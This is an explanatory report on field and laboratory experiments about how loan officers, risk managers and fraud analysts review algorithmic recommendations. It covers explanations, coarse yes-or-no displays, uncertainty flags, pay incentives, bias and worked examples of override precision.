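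A hypothetical example shows why the cue is so useful. A model is right on 900 of 1,000 applications. Its stated reasons conflict in 100 of them, and it is right on 54 of those and 846 of the other 900. An officer who overrode recommendations at random would be right 46% of the time when the reasons conflict, but only 6% of the time otherwise. Overrides improve accuracy when more than half of them are right, so in the conflicting cases the officer needs to do only slightly better than random. Conflicting reasons may partly indicate that the applicant is close to the cut-off, where the model is wrong more often anyway.

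The experiment varied what evaluators could see, not how strongly they were urged to be critical, although ASU News writes that loan officers decided better when they "were encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations. Lu said that the rationale made overrides more selective without substantially raising the rate of disagreement. A manager who only told staff to challenge the model more often might get more overrides without making them more selective.

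The evaluators also had to commit to a decision before seeing the recommendation, which many lenders do not require. This may have protected them from automation bias. Simply reconsidering a file can also improve a decision, so some of the gain over their first decisions may not have come from the algorithm. A comparison group that reconsidered each file without a recommendation would show how much.

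### Giving the reviewer enough to check

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) report a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied the amount of information about applicants, whether evaluators worked with the machine, and whether it explained its recommendations. Evaluators added nothing to the machine's decisions when they had only a large volume of information or only an explanation. When they had both, their involvement significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone.

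The researchers had expected something like this from dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate analysis. *Better together* (2025), an article from Lu's business school, the W. P. Carey School of Business, explains that the researchers wanted to push loan officers into slow analysis. People generally think more deeply when a task is challenging, and a large amount of information made the task harder. When evaluators also received an explanation, they reconsidered the case and connected newly noticed facts with others that they had overlooked and that could correct the machine's mistake.

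An evaluator with a full file can also check the explanation against it. If a machine's explanation for refusing a shopkeeper is unstable income, an evaluator who can see two years of sales may recognise that the business is seasonal. An evaluator who sees only last month's income has little basis for accepting or distrusting the explanation. This would explain the harm the rationale did in the limited-information condition of the other experiment, although neither result proves it.

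The two experiments only partly agree. Lu and Zhang found that people improved on the machine only when they had both extensive information and explanations, while Wang and colleagues report an overall improvement that varied across their four conditions. The outcomes also differ. A default rate covers only people who received loans, so a reviewer can reduce it by rejecting more applicants, including some who would have repaid. But Lu and Zhang also report that the combination of information and explanations made predictions more accurate, which suggests that extra caution does not fully explain the improvement.

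The evaluators' reconsideration also narrowed gender gaps in the decisions. Such a gap can favour either sex. In another microlending study on Lu's page, Hu, Huang, Li and Lu found that human evaluators favoured women, and estimated that removing this bias would increase both profits and fairness.

Lu and Zhang worked on both experiments, and the same Chinese research grant supported both, so it would be a mistake to count them as independent confirmation of each other. Wang and colleagues' abstract does not name the lender, and it is unclear from either abstract whether the experiments share a company or data. Replication by another team at a different lender would add much more than a third result from the same setting.

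What applicants write also affects how much a reviewer can learn from a file. In *From Signal to Noise*, a study under review that Lu's research page summarises, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. The researchers varied the share of applicants who wrote with a language model from 0% to 75%. When 15% to 30% used one, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers, and defaults did not change. When 60% to 75% did, the applications sounded alike, evaluators put in less effort and were more reluctant to approve loans, and the loan portfolio performed worse.

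Two other field experiments on Lu's page, also under review, added prompts to the task. Evaluators made more accurate decisions when they had to consider the applicant's perspective and circumstances. Presenting evaluators as the main authority made them process information more deeply and use the AI's advice more selectively, but the only finding in the summary about the effectiveness of their decisions is that it did not fall.

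Research on radiologists also suggests that extra facts can help a reviewer more than a prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that contextual information the AI lacked improved radiologists' performance on average, but AI predictions did not. A loan officer who phones an applicant is also looking for information the AI lacks, though reading a scan is very different from judging a borrower.

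### Replacing the score with a yes or no

In an experiment in *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), loan specialists made better use of a message that an applicant's chance of repaying was above 50% than of a model's specific estimate, such as 63%, even though the estimate contains more information. The 149 specialists were in the United States and had worked in lending for an average of 12 years. Each decided 50 applications, based on real ones from the lender Home Credit, and earned a 10-cent bonus for every correct decision. They saw the loan amount and repayments, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three outside credit scores. Each specialist worked under all five conditions, in random order.

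| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's estimated chance of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the estimate was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the estimate was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the estimate was above 70% | 67% |

The two-point improvement from the numerical estimate could easily be chance. Specialists did best with the message that used a 50% threshold, and they decided about 7% faster with it than with the number. But approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and the AI alone 82%. Specialists who saw the number were less accurate than the AI alone because they did not always follow it, and the best display closed only about a third of that gap.

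The specialists lost accuracy because they gave too much weight to their own reading of the file. The AI had already used every fact in it, so the specialists had nothing to add. A reviewer in this situation can make the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. A calculation with odds (the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default) can illustrate this.

Suppose two-thirds of applicants repay, so the starting odds are 2. The AI gives one applicant a 60% chance, or odds of 1.5, partly because the applicant has just changed jobs. The specialist notices the new job too and, from the file alone, would put the odds at 1. The AI has cut the starting odds by a quarter and the specialist has cut them by half. If the specialist treats these as separate pieces of evidence, the result is

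2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75,

which is a 43% chance of repayment, and the specialist refuses. The correct figure is still 60%, because the AI had already considered the new job.

If the screen shows only that the estimate is above 50%, the specialist has to think about everyone in that group. Suppose 85% of them repay. Their odds are 5.67, or 2.83 times the starting level, and the same double counting gives

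2 × 2.83 × 0.5 = 2.83,

which is a 74% chance. The specialist now approves. The estimate is no more accurate than before, but the decision is right. The coarser message works by grouping close calls with clear ones, where the specialist and the AI would agree.

The threshold matters, as the poor results for 30% and 70% show. Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend the point at which someone relying on the AI alone would approve. In their experiment this was 50%, because specialists earned the same bonus for a correct approval as for a correct refusal. A lender that earns 500 on a good loan and loses 5,000 on a bad one should use about 91%. If it showed its officers a "yes" for everyone above 50%, it would encourage them to make loans that lose money.

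Lenders already use coarse displays, such as the traffic light at the German banks. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that the automated systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the American mortgage companies, sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer". Their experiment gives such lenders a reason to test where they set the boundaries between categories. It is weaker evidence for hiding the number from an officer who can find out something new about the applicant. The adviser who knew about the couple's severance payment would have had good reason to ask whether the system had refused them narrowly or by a wide margin.

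Male and female specialists performed similarly without AI, but men's accuracy improved nearly four times as much with it. Less experienced specialists gained more than experienced ones. When participants could choose a display, 69 wanted the number, 45 a yes or no, and 35 no AI. Using a statistical model, Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing the best display for each person from past decisions would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. However, the decisions in the experiment were hypothetical, with little money at stake.

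### Explanations that draw attention away from a mistake

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), by FCA staff and two university researchers, tested explanations of algorithmic credit decisions on 8,860 UK adults. Participants were asked to imagine being the applicant in five cases. In each case, they saw the applicant's details, the algorithm's decision and an explanation, and then accepted or challenged the decision. Two decisions, one approval and one refusal, were correct, and the other three were wrongful refusals.

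The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had not used, and compared the applicant with past applicants. The second showed only the factors the algorithm had used, their importance and whether they helped or hurt the application. The third combined these factors with details of the data, and the fourth also gave the exact decision rule. The table shows correct judgements and, in the last row, the share of participants who felt confident about challenging a mistake. The last three columns give differences from the simplest explanation in percentage points.

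| | List of available data | Factors used | Factors and data details | Factors, data details and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Refusal based on a false record | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 (ns) |
| Refusal relying too much on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal ignoring relevant factors | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident about challenging a mistake | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

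Fuller explanations slightly helped people notice a false record, such as a debt collection account that the applicant had never had, but made it harder to notice flaws in the algorithm's reasoning. In one case, the algorithm refused an applicant with an income of £180,000 solely because of debt collection accounts. Participants who saw the exact rule were much less likely to object. Belton and colleagues suggest that people may check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of asking whether the rule makes sense. Or the extra detail may give them more to search through. Participants with fuller explanations judged less accurately but felt more confident.

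Participants were not lending staff, so these results apply most directly to customers deciding whether to appeal. The experiment also can't show that explanations are worse than none, because every participant received some explanation. Three of the four refusals were wrong, so someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal would have scored 80%. Participants did not do this, as about 94% correctly accepted the justified refusal, but a bank's reviewers would see far fewer mistakes and might find them harder to spot.

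The results are compatible with those from the microlending experiments. A rationale can reveal a conflict among the factors an algorithm used, but a rationale that lists only those factors does not show what the algorithm left out. The evaluators in Lu and Zhang's experiment had extensive information to fill that gap. A sensible display for a loan officer might therefore list the model's main reasons alongside the important facts in the file that the model did not use. None of these experiments tested exactly that display with professional lenders.

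### Flagging uncertain recommendations

A lender could also tell the officer when the model is unsure. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. Under selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain recommendation and the officer decides without it, much like a German risk analyst who receives a yellow light. Under selective friction, the officer sees the recommendation with a flag marking it as uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the flag on legal grounds, partly because withholding recommendations would send some groups of applicants into a separate and less consistent process. They did not test either design on lenders, and they regard the flag's effect on decision quality as uncertain.

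They measure uncertainty by entropy. If *p* is the model's estimated chance that the applicant will repay, then

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of either outcome and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%. The lender sets the entropy threshold above which the flag appears. At a threshold of 0.72, for example, the system flags everyone with an estimated chance between about 20% and 80%.

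Sargeant and colleagues distinguish four results of a flagged recommendation, based on what the model recommends and what the lender decides. Each result is good or bad depending on whether the applicant would have repaid.

| Model's uncertain recommendation | Lender's decision | If the applicant would have repaid | If the applicant would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | A wrongful refusal stands | The lender avoids a loss |
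| Approve | Refuse | The override creates a wrongful refusal | The override prevents a loss |
| Approve | Approve | The lender makes a good loan | A wrongful approval stands |
| Refuse | Approve | The override corrects a wrongful refusal | The override creates a loss |

When a loan officer follows a flagged recommendation, an observer can't tell from the decision whether the flag worked, because the officer may have examined the file carefully and agreed, or ignored the warning. The lender would need other evidence, such as the time spent on the file or a note of what the officer checked.

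Sargeant and colleagues are most concerned about the applicant whom the model would approve but the loan officer refuses. The officer may know something that the model does not, but may also be acting on prejudice or a general dislike of uncertain predictions. If so, the flag has harmed an applicant who would have received a loan under full automation. People from groups with little credit history are especially exposed to this, because models tend to be less certain about them.

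Such overrides can harm applicants and still benefit the lender, because avoiding a few defaults can save more than the lender loses by turning away many good customers. The flag would then look successful in the lender's profit figures even if most refused applicants would have repaid.

A flag that the model is uncertain could help an applicant most when it leads an officer to override a refusal. The officer may recognise that the model is unsure only because the applicant has a short credit history, and look for other evidence. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this happens often, citing a finding by Angelova and colleagues that most decision-makers' overrides either were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. Sargeant and colleagues describe these as lenders' overrides, but Angelova and colleagues studied decisions about defendants awaiting trial. The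 finding is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence about loan officers, who can often ask the applicant for more information.

Another drawback of entropy for lenders is that it is highest when repayment and default are equally likely, while a lender's hardest decisions are near its cut-off. If the lender needs a 91% chance of repayment to make a profit, an applicant at exactly 91% is the closest call. That applicant's entropy is only about 0.44, so a flag set at 0.72 would not appear, though it would for an applicant at 50%, whom the lender should clearly refuse unless someone finds new information. A flag based on the distance from the lender's own cut-off would direct officers to more useful cases.

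Sargeant and colleagues warn that the effect of flags also depends on training, the lender's culture and how often flags appear, since staff may stop responding to a warning they see constantly. Even a rare and well-placed flag reflects only the model's uncertainty. The German system had recorded no income for the couple with the severance payment, and a statistical model with the same data might have been confident enough to refuse them without raising a flag. The adviser had reason to question the refusal because he knew about the payment.

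## Incentives, workload and prejudice in human review

Pay, habit, prejudice and fatigue can all affect a reviewer's decisions, though the evidence is clearest for pay. Two loan officers who see the same information may decide differently because one earns a bonus for each loan or prefers applicants from his own country.

### Pay for loan volume

In 2005, one of the largest commercial banks in the United States began to pay about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division partly according to how much they lent. To encourage these officers to seek out customers, the bank cut their salaries by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollars lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly the officer reached decisions. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) compared these officers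 with colleagues who stayed on a fixed salary.

Officers at this bank checked the applicant's documents and credit scores, interviewed the owner and summed up their opinion in a risk rating from 1 to 10. The bank's computer then suggested broad terms, and the officer and the branch manager made the decision. Because the computer did not recommend approval or refusal, the experiment does not measure overrides directly.

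A merger had left the bank with two personnel computer systems, and it gave the bonus to the officers recorded in one of them. The bank did not choose the group at random, but in 2004 the two groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions.

| | Salary group, 2004 | Salary group, 2005 | Bonus group, 2004 | Bonus group, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 6,920 | 7,564 | 7,996 | 7,788 |
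| Share approved | 45% | 51% | 44% | 59% |
| Loans made | 2,192 | 2,744 | 2,548 | 3,680 |
| Average loan | $225,000 | $253,000 | $216,000 | $301,000 |
| Loans larger than the customer requested | 3.5% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 17.4% |
| Default within a year | 4.2% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.2% |

Agarwal and Ben-David estimate that the bonus raised the number of new loans by 31% and their average size by 15%. Officers approved a larger share of applications and often lent more than the customer had asked for, while the number and quality of applications hardly changed. The 31% is an average across officers and months, and the bank's totals suggest a smaller effect. Lending grew by 44% in the bonus group and 25% in the salary group, so the bonus group's lending was only about 15% higher than it would have been at the salary group's growth rate.

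The default rate, meaning the share of loans at least 90 days late within a year, rose 24%, from 4.2% to 5.2%. After adjusting for officer, industry and month, the researchers estimated the increase at 1.2 percentage points, or about 28%. Yet the borrowers' credit scores and interest rates were similar to those in the salary group.

The researchers conclude that officers were ignoring unfavourable soft information, such as something worrying in the interview. In the bonus group, outside credit scores had nearly twice as much influence on approval, a change that is well established. The officer's own risk rating had about two-thirds less influence, though this could be chance. Loan size also explains some of the defaults. Even in the salary group, loans larger than the customer had requested were 2.8 percentage points more likely to default.

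The bonus may even have made decisions more accurate, if accuracy is measured by counting mistakes. If all the additional defaults came from the additional loans, between 8% and 11% of those loans defaulted in the first year, depending on the estimate of the increase. By that measure, refusing them would usually have been a mistake. However, the loans ran for five years, and a default rate twice the usual level can easily wipe out the interest on the good loans. Agarwal and Ben-David do not report profit, but the bank's risk managers thought the defaults serious enough to recommend ending the scheme.

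### Why the default model stopped working

Agarwal and Ben-David also built a stand-in for a bank's default model. They fitted it to 2004 loans, using the amount requested, the collateral and outside credit scores, and then used it to predict 2005 defaults. Borrowers with a higher predicted risk defaulted more often in the salary group, but the predictions had no detectable relationship with default in the bonus group.

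A bank fits its default model to loans that its officers chose to make, so the model's predictions depend on how they chose. Suppose 1,000 applicants look strong on paper. Officers interview them, find a serious problem with 100 and refuse those, and 18 of the other 900 default. A model fitted to these loans would predict a default rate of 2% for strong-looking applicants. Suppose it also predicts 6% for weak-looking ones, whom officers examine closely. The officers then stop asking strong-looking applicants difficult questions and approve all 1,000. If 42 of the 100 problem cases default, the rate in this group rises to 6%, the same as for weak-looking borrowers. The model has the same data and gives the same predictions as before, but it no longer separates good borrowers from bad ones.

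Less careful interviews are one possible cause, but the study has better evidence for another, the size of the loans. The model still worked for bonus-group loans that were no larger than the customer had requested, but failed for those that were larger. Agarwal and Ben-David explain that the bank had made few such loans before, so the model had little relevant data. Another, simpler reason is that the model used the amount requested, so a customer who asked for $200,000 got the same prediction whether the bank lent $200,000 or $300,000.

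Under either explanation, the officers' conduct made the model's record worse. A bank that looked only at that record might conclude that the model had become unreliable and give its officers more discretion. If a lender automates its decisions, a model that performed well on loans screened by officers may do worse without that screening.

### Habitual adjustments to a scorecard

The bonus gave officers a reason to see too little risk. Staff whose job is to control risk may see too much. In *Managers versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) studied how managers at a large American bank revised the risk ratings proposed by a points-based scorecard. The managers set the final ratings, on a scale where 15 is the riskiest. The data covered 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers from 2010 to 2018.

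Managers left 55% of the ratings unchanged, raised 28% and lowered 17%. Of the 13,149 cases the scorecard rated 9, for example, they moved 3,133 to 10 or 11 and 1,304 to 7 or 8. Harding and Vasconcelos attribute this caution to the bank's division of labour. The bank judged its loan officers by how many deals they made, and the managers who set the ratings by how much risk the bank took.

The researchers then tried to predict the managers' final ratings from the scorecard and the other data the bank held. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, matched the final rating in 95.9% of cases. Even if all its errors were on ratings that managers had changed, it would have predicted about 91% of the changes exactly. The bank had also recorded impressions that would normally count as soft information, such as whether a company's management had warned the bank of trouble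 during a downturn. Adding these and other non-financial facts, such as the industry, improved the predictions by only 0.6 points.

If a bank can calculate an override from data it already has, the override contains no additional information about the borrower. Let *x* stand for everything in the bank's records. When the override depends only on *x*,

probability of default given *x* and the override = probability of default given *x*.

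The override may still be right. A scorecard uses only part of *x*, and managers may be correcting a real flaw, such as a failure to distinguish between industries. In that case, the bank can build the correction into the model. If managers are only being cautious in general, the bank could get the same result by raising its cut-off.

The overrides that the random forest failed to predict might be more valuable, because they could reflect something a manager had found out, but they could also be noise. At the Chinese small-business lender that Liu studied, the part of officers' decisions that a model could not reproduce helped predict whether a loan made money. Harding and Vasconcelos can't say whether this was also true of the overrides they studied, because they chose not to use later defaults. They had only 359 defaults, and the bank often renegotiated a troubled loan before it defaulted.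 Their study shows that the overrides were predictable, but not whether they improved the ratings.

The managers may also have been less predictable than 95.9% suggests. Customers appear in the data more than eight times on average, and some appear more than 50 times. The researchers tested the model on ratings it had not seen, but they do not mention keeping all of a customer's ratings in either the training data or the test data. If they did not, the model could have recognised a company from its accounts and repeated a manager's earlier rating, which is much easier than predicting a manager's rating of a new customer.

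Harding and Vasconcelos suggest that a few managers accounted for most of the deviations from the predictions. Of the 328 managers, 14 differed significantly from the average at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 16, so this is weak evidence that individual managers had distinctive habits.

### Overseeing fair and discriminatory recommendations

A reviewer's preferences can also affect which recommendations they follow. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. They assigned 460 to decide without AI, 474 to use a "fair" AI and 477 to use a "generic" AI that discriminated.

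The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already taken part in two tasks. For the lending decisions, each had received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and could return any amount. They returned 108 on average. The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing the applicants' age, education, income, gender, nationality and interview score. Those in banking earned whatever one of their chosen applicants had repaid.

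The generic AI used all of these facts and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair AI left out gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The warned participants still followed the generic AI as readily as the others followed the fair AI.

| | Gender | Nationality |
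|---|---|---|
| No AI | Choices favoured women | Choices favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear bias | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Choices favoured men | Choices favoured Germans |

Human oversight failed to remove discrimination by the generic AI. The professionals had favoured women when they decided alone, but the AI reversed that preference. The fair AI's recommendations ignored nationality, so the nationality bias in decisions made with it came from the participants. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Personal preferences influenced decisions about as much with either AI as without one. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team responsible for the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

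That conclusion is sound, but oversight may still have weakened the AI's bias. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The generic AI acting alone would probably have favoured men much more strongly. The researchers do not report that comparison, so the experiment shows that discrimination persisted after human review, but not how much the review reduced it.

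The same reluctance to follow advice lowered participants' earnings. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, yet those with AI earned no more than those without. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion. A reviewer who ignores a discriminatory model may therefore reduce its bias but make worse predictions. The generic lending model was right in 91.7% of cases and the fair one in 84.5%. Those figures come from a small sample without a separate final test, so they are a poor guide to how much accuracy a real lender would lose by using a fair model.

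The results on discrimination do not separate lending from hiring, and returning money in a game is different from repaying a bank loan. The finding that human evaluators favoured women is more believable because a microlending study described earlier also found this. But human review does not always add prejudice, since Lu and Zhang's evaluators narrowed the gender gaps when they had extensive information and an explanation.

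### Workload and rare mistakes

The American bank's bonus also rewarded speed, and officers in the scheme cut their average decision time by about three days, from roughly 40. Haste may have contributed to the defaults, but the bonus rewarded volume too, so the experiment can't separate the effects of speed and volume. At the Chinese lender where officers had the final say, they added less value during their busiest hours, at least in the second half of 2024.

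Other evidence on how well people detect mistakes comes from general experiments, not from studies of bank staff under pressure. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, cites an online laboratory experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article that researchers wrote for The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Neither experiment measured workload, but the results give lenders reason to doubt that practice alone will make their staff better at spotting errors.

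A more accurate model can make review harmful even if the reviewer stays attentive. Suppose an officer reviews 2,000 recommendations, catches 60% of the wrong ones and overrides 5% of the right ones.

| Model's accuracy | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Override precision | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 240 | 80 | 75% | 88.0% |
| 90% | 120 | 90 | 57% | 91.5% |
| 95% | 60 | 95 | 39% | 93.3% |
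| 98% | 24 | 98 | 20% | 94.3% |

The officer is equally good at the task in every row, but starts to reduce accuracy once the model is right more than about 92% of the time. A manager could easily miss this because final accuracy keeps rising as the model improves, and the override rate falls from 16% to 6%, which looks like growing trust in a better model.

Fatigue would move the break-even point. With the 90% model, an officer who was tired enough to catch only 45% of the mistakes would correct 90 and introduce 90, leaving accuracy unchanged. But if a default costs ten times what a good loan earns, overrides that refuse a loan can be profitable even at the 20% precision in the last row.

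### What lenders have tried

Defaults rose after the bank introduced the volume bonus, even though it already had several safeguards. Officers lost the bonus if a later review judged more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. The branch manager, whose career depended on the success of credit decisions, took part in each one. Officers had to justify any departure from the bank's usual practices, and risk managers watched local overrides closely.

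The likely reason is that these checks relied on the file. An officer who ignored a worrying interview and approved a borrower with good credit scores had not departed from normal practice, and someone who read the file afterwards might find nothing wrong. The safeguards may still have prevented worse losses, but the bank did not try the bonus without them. Agarwal and Ben-David summarise a similar result from an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper with loan officers in India. Officers who earned more for making more loans approved more applications, and loan quality fell.

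Paying for quality instead had mixed results at the Chinese lender. Officers made better use of some soft information but did more harm when they were busy or behind on approvals. Separating the people who find customers from those who assess them removes the direct reward for approving a bad loan. At the bank with the scorecard, where these roles were separate, staff tended to raise risk ratings. Without data on defaults, nobody can tell whether they were too cautious.

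Written reasons are more useful if someone later compares them with what happened to the loan. A bank could then see, for example, that overrides based on an explained lawsuit tend to succeed and that those based on a general impression do not. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the Joint Research Centre experiment, recommends letting reviewers justify their overrides and showing them data on their own performance and biases. In follow-up interviews, participants had asked for clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions were right. The researchers did not test these proposals. They did test removing gender and nationality from the model, which eliminated the gender bias in final choices but not the nationality bias.

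Rotating officers among borrowers or branches might limit favouritism, but it would also give them less time to get to know a customer. None of these experiments tested rotation. It would have done little about the volume bonus, because officers who move to another branch keep the same incentive.

Walter advises using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The American bank came closest to collecting such proof when its risk managers compared the bonus group's actual and expected defaults every month. The bank cancelled the scheme at the beginning of 2006. It had run for a year by then, partly because a loan counts as a default only once payment is at least 90 days late.

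## Human review of fraud and money-laundering alerts

An analyst who reviews suspicious payments may have only minutes to decide whether each one is fraudulent. Fraud is rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, and a bank has a limited number of people to check them. Analysts can correct a false alarm by releasing the payment, but they can't correct a missed fraud, because payments that raise no alert never reach them.

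### What review does to a million payments

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 80% of the frauds and raises a false alarm on 1% of the honest payments. That makes 800 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only 7.4% of the alerts involve fraud. Most alerts are false despite the 1% false-alarm rate because there are 999 honest payments for every fraud.

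If the bank automatically blocked every flagged payment, it would block more than 12 honest payments for each fraud it stopped. If analysts instead reviewed all 10,790 alerts and correctly judged 90% of the frauds and 90% of the honest payments, they would block 720 frauds and 999 honest payments. Precision, the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent, would rise from 7.4% to 42%. Recall, the share of all frauds that the bank stops, would fall from 80% to 72%.

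Every payment the analysts release is an override when compared with automatic blocking. They release 8,991 honest payments and 80 frauds, so their override precision is 99.1%, only 6.5 percentage points higher than the 92.6% expected from releasing alerts at random. Overall accuracy is an even less useful measure, because a bank that let every payment through would score higher than the reviewed system. That bank would make 1,000 mistakes in a million payments, an accuracy of 99.90%, while the reviewed system makes 1,279, an accuracy of 99.87%.

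The analysts spare 112 honest customers a blocked payment for every fraud they wrongly release. If a fraud costs the bank 2,000 and a wrongly blocked payment costs it 50, their work saves the bank about 450,000 in blocked payments and loses it 160,000 in fraud. At six minutes per alert, the review takes 1,079 hours, so it pays for itself if an analyst's time costs less than about 268 an hour.

Automatically blocking every alert is a weak comparison, however, because the bank set its detector to raise many alerts, expecting people to sort them. Without analysts, it could choose a stricter cut-off. If that cut-off caught 72% of frauds with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would match the reviewed system at almost no cost. To find out what the analysts contribute, the bank has to compare them with the best automatic rule it could use instead.

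### Two experiments with the same three analysts

Many firms send only the doubtful cases to people. At one large online retailer, a model scored each purchase from 0 to 1,000 for its risk of fraud. The retailer automatically approved purchases scoring below 500 and rejected those above 617. Analysts reviewed the purchases in between, along with some that the retailer's own rules flagged.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested what information to show the retailer's three professional analysts. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. The analysts first judged purchases from the payment details and customer history alone, then with the model's score, and finally with the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six factors that most influenced the score, showing those that raised the suspicion of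 fraud in red and those that lowered it in green.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai repeated the experiment with the same analysts and a more realistic design. The team gave the analysts purchases they had not seen before.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Frauds caught, first study | Seconds, first study | Accuracy, second study | Frauds caught, second study | Seconds, second study |
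|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 62% | 36% | 60 | 77% | 49% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 45 | 82% | 49% | 51 |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 38–41% | 58–67 |

The ranges cover three methods of generating explanations. In the first study, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, although this could be due to chance. In the second, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, and explanations slowed them down without detectably improving accuracy. Explanations built from random or irrelevant facts, such as the last digits of an internet address, led to similar decisions. Analysts still felt more confident with the genuine explanations, as did members of the public who judged loan refusals in the FCA experiment.

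In the first study, Jesus and colleagues selected purchases so that half were fraudulent, although the true share among reviewed purchases was 15%. In the second, Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the true share, showed the analysts 500 purchases in each condition instead of 200 or 300, and let them escalate cases to a senior colleague, as they could at work.

The share of fraud explains why the two studies found different levels of accuracy. Analysts who expect little fraud approve most purchases, which is a poor strategy when half are fraudulent. Applying the first study's error rates with payment data alone to a sample with 15% fraud gives an accuracy of 77%, the same as in the second study. But the same calculation gives 72% with the score, so the score would still have appeared to reduce accuracy. The reversal in the score's effect must have another cause, such as a change in how the analysts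 used the score, or chance, since the drop in the first study was significant only at the 10% level.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also measured the money that mistakes cost the retailer. They assumed that an honest sale was worth four times its price, counting the customer's future purchases. Approving a fraud cost three times the price. Blocking an honest purchase cost 0.8 times the price, because the customer might use another card and would probably come back. The measure was therefore

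revenue lost = (0.8 × value of honest purchases blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all honest purchases).

The analysts' mistakes lost the retailer 9.5% of its possible revenue when they saw only payment data and 8.9% when they also saw the score, a difference that could easily be chance. Their accuracy was almost six points higher with the score, but mainly because they blocked fewer honest customers, a mistake that cost the retailer less than approving a fraudulent payment.

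The formula also shows that the analysts saved the retailer money, even though they made more mistakes than they would have by approving every purchase. Approving every purchase in the sample would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But it would have cost the retailer about 13% of its possible revenue if frauds and honest purchases had the same average value.

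The gain in speed is uncertain. The researchers added ten minutes for each purchase escalated to a senior colleague, and assumed that the colleague always decided correctly. With the score, escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of purchases, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The analysts' own decisions became only about six seconds faster. Practice may also have helped, because the analysts in both studies worked through the stages in the same order.

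Neither experiment included purchases that the model decided alone, so the results can't show whether the analysts did better than a single automatic cut-off within the review band. The purchases date from 2019, and both fraud and the models that detect it have changed since, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The contrast between the studies is still a reason for banks to be cautious about testing reviewers on an artificial mix of cases.

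### Choosing who reviews each alert

The retailer sent people the purchases that the model was unsure about. But a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the analyst. Learning to defer is a method in which an algorithm also estimates how likely each analyst is to be right, then assigns each case to the model or to a particular analyst.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) describe a version of learning to defer for fraud teams in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. A first model scans all cases and raises alerts. The system then uses past alerts with known outcomes to train two more models. One estimates the chance that an alert is fraud, which also gives the chance that an automatic decision would be right. The other uses the alert's details and the analyst's identity to estimate the chance that this analyst would decide correctly.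 Earlier methods usually needed every analyst's opinion on every training case, but this one needs only one opinion per case, which is all that most firms have.

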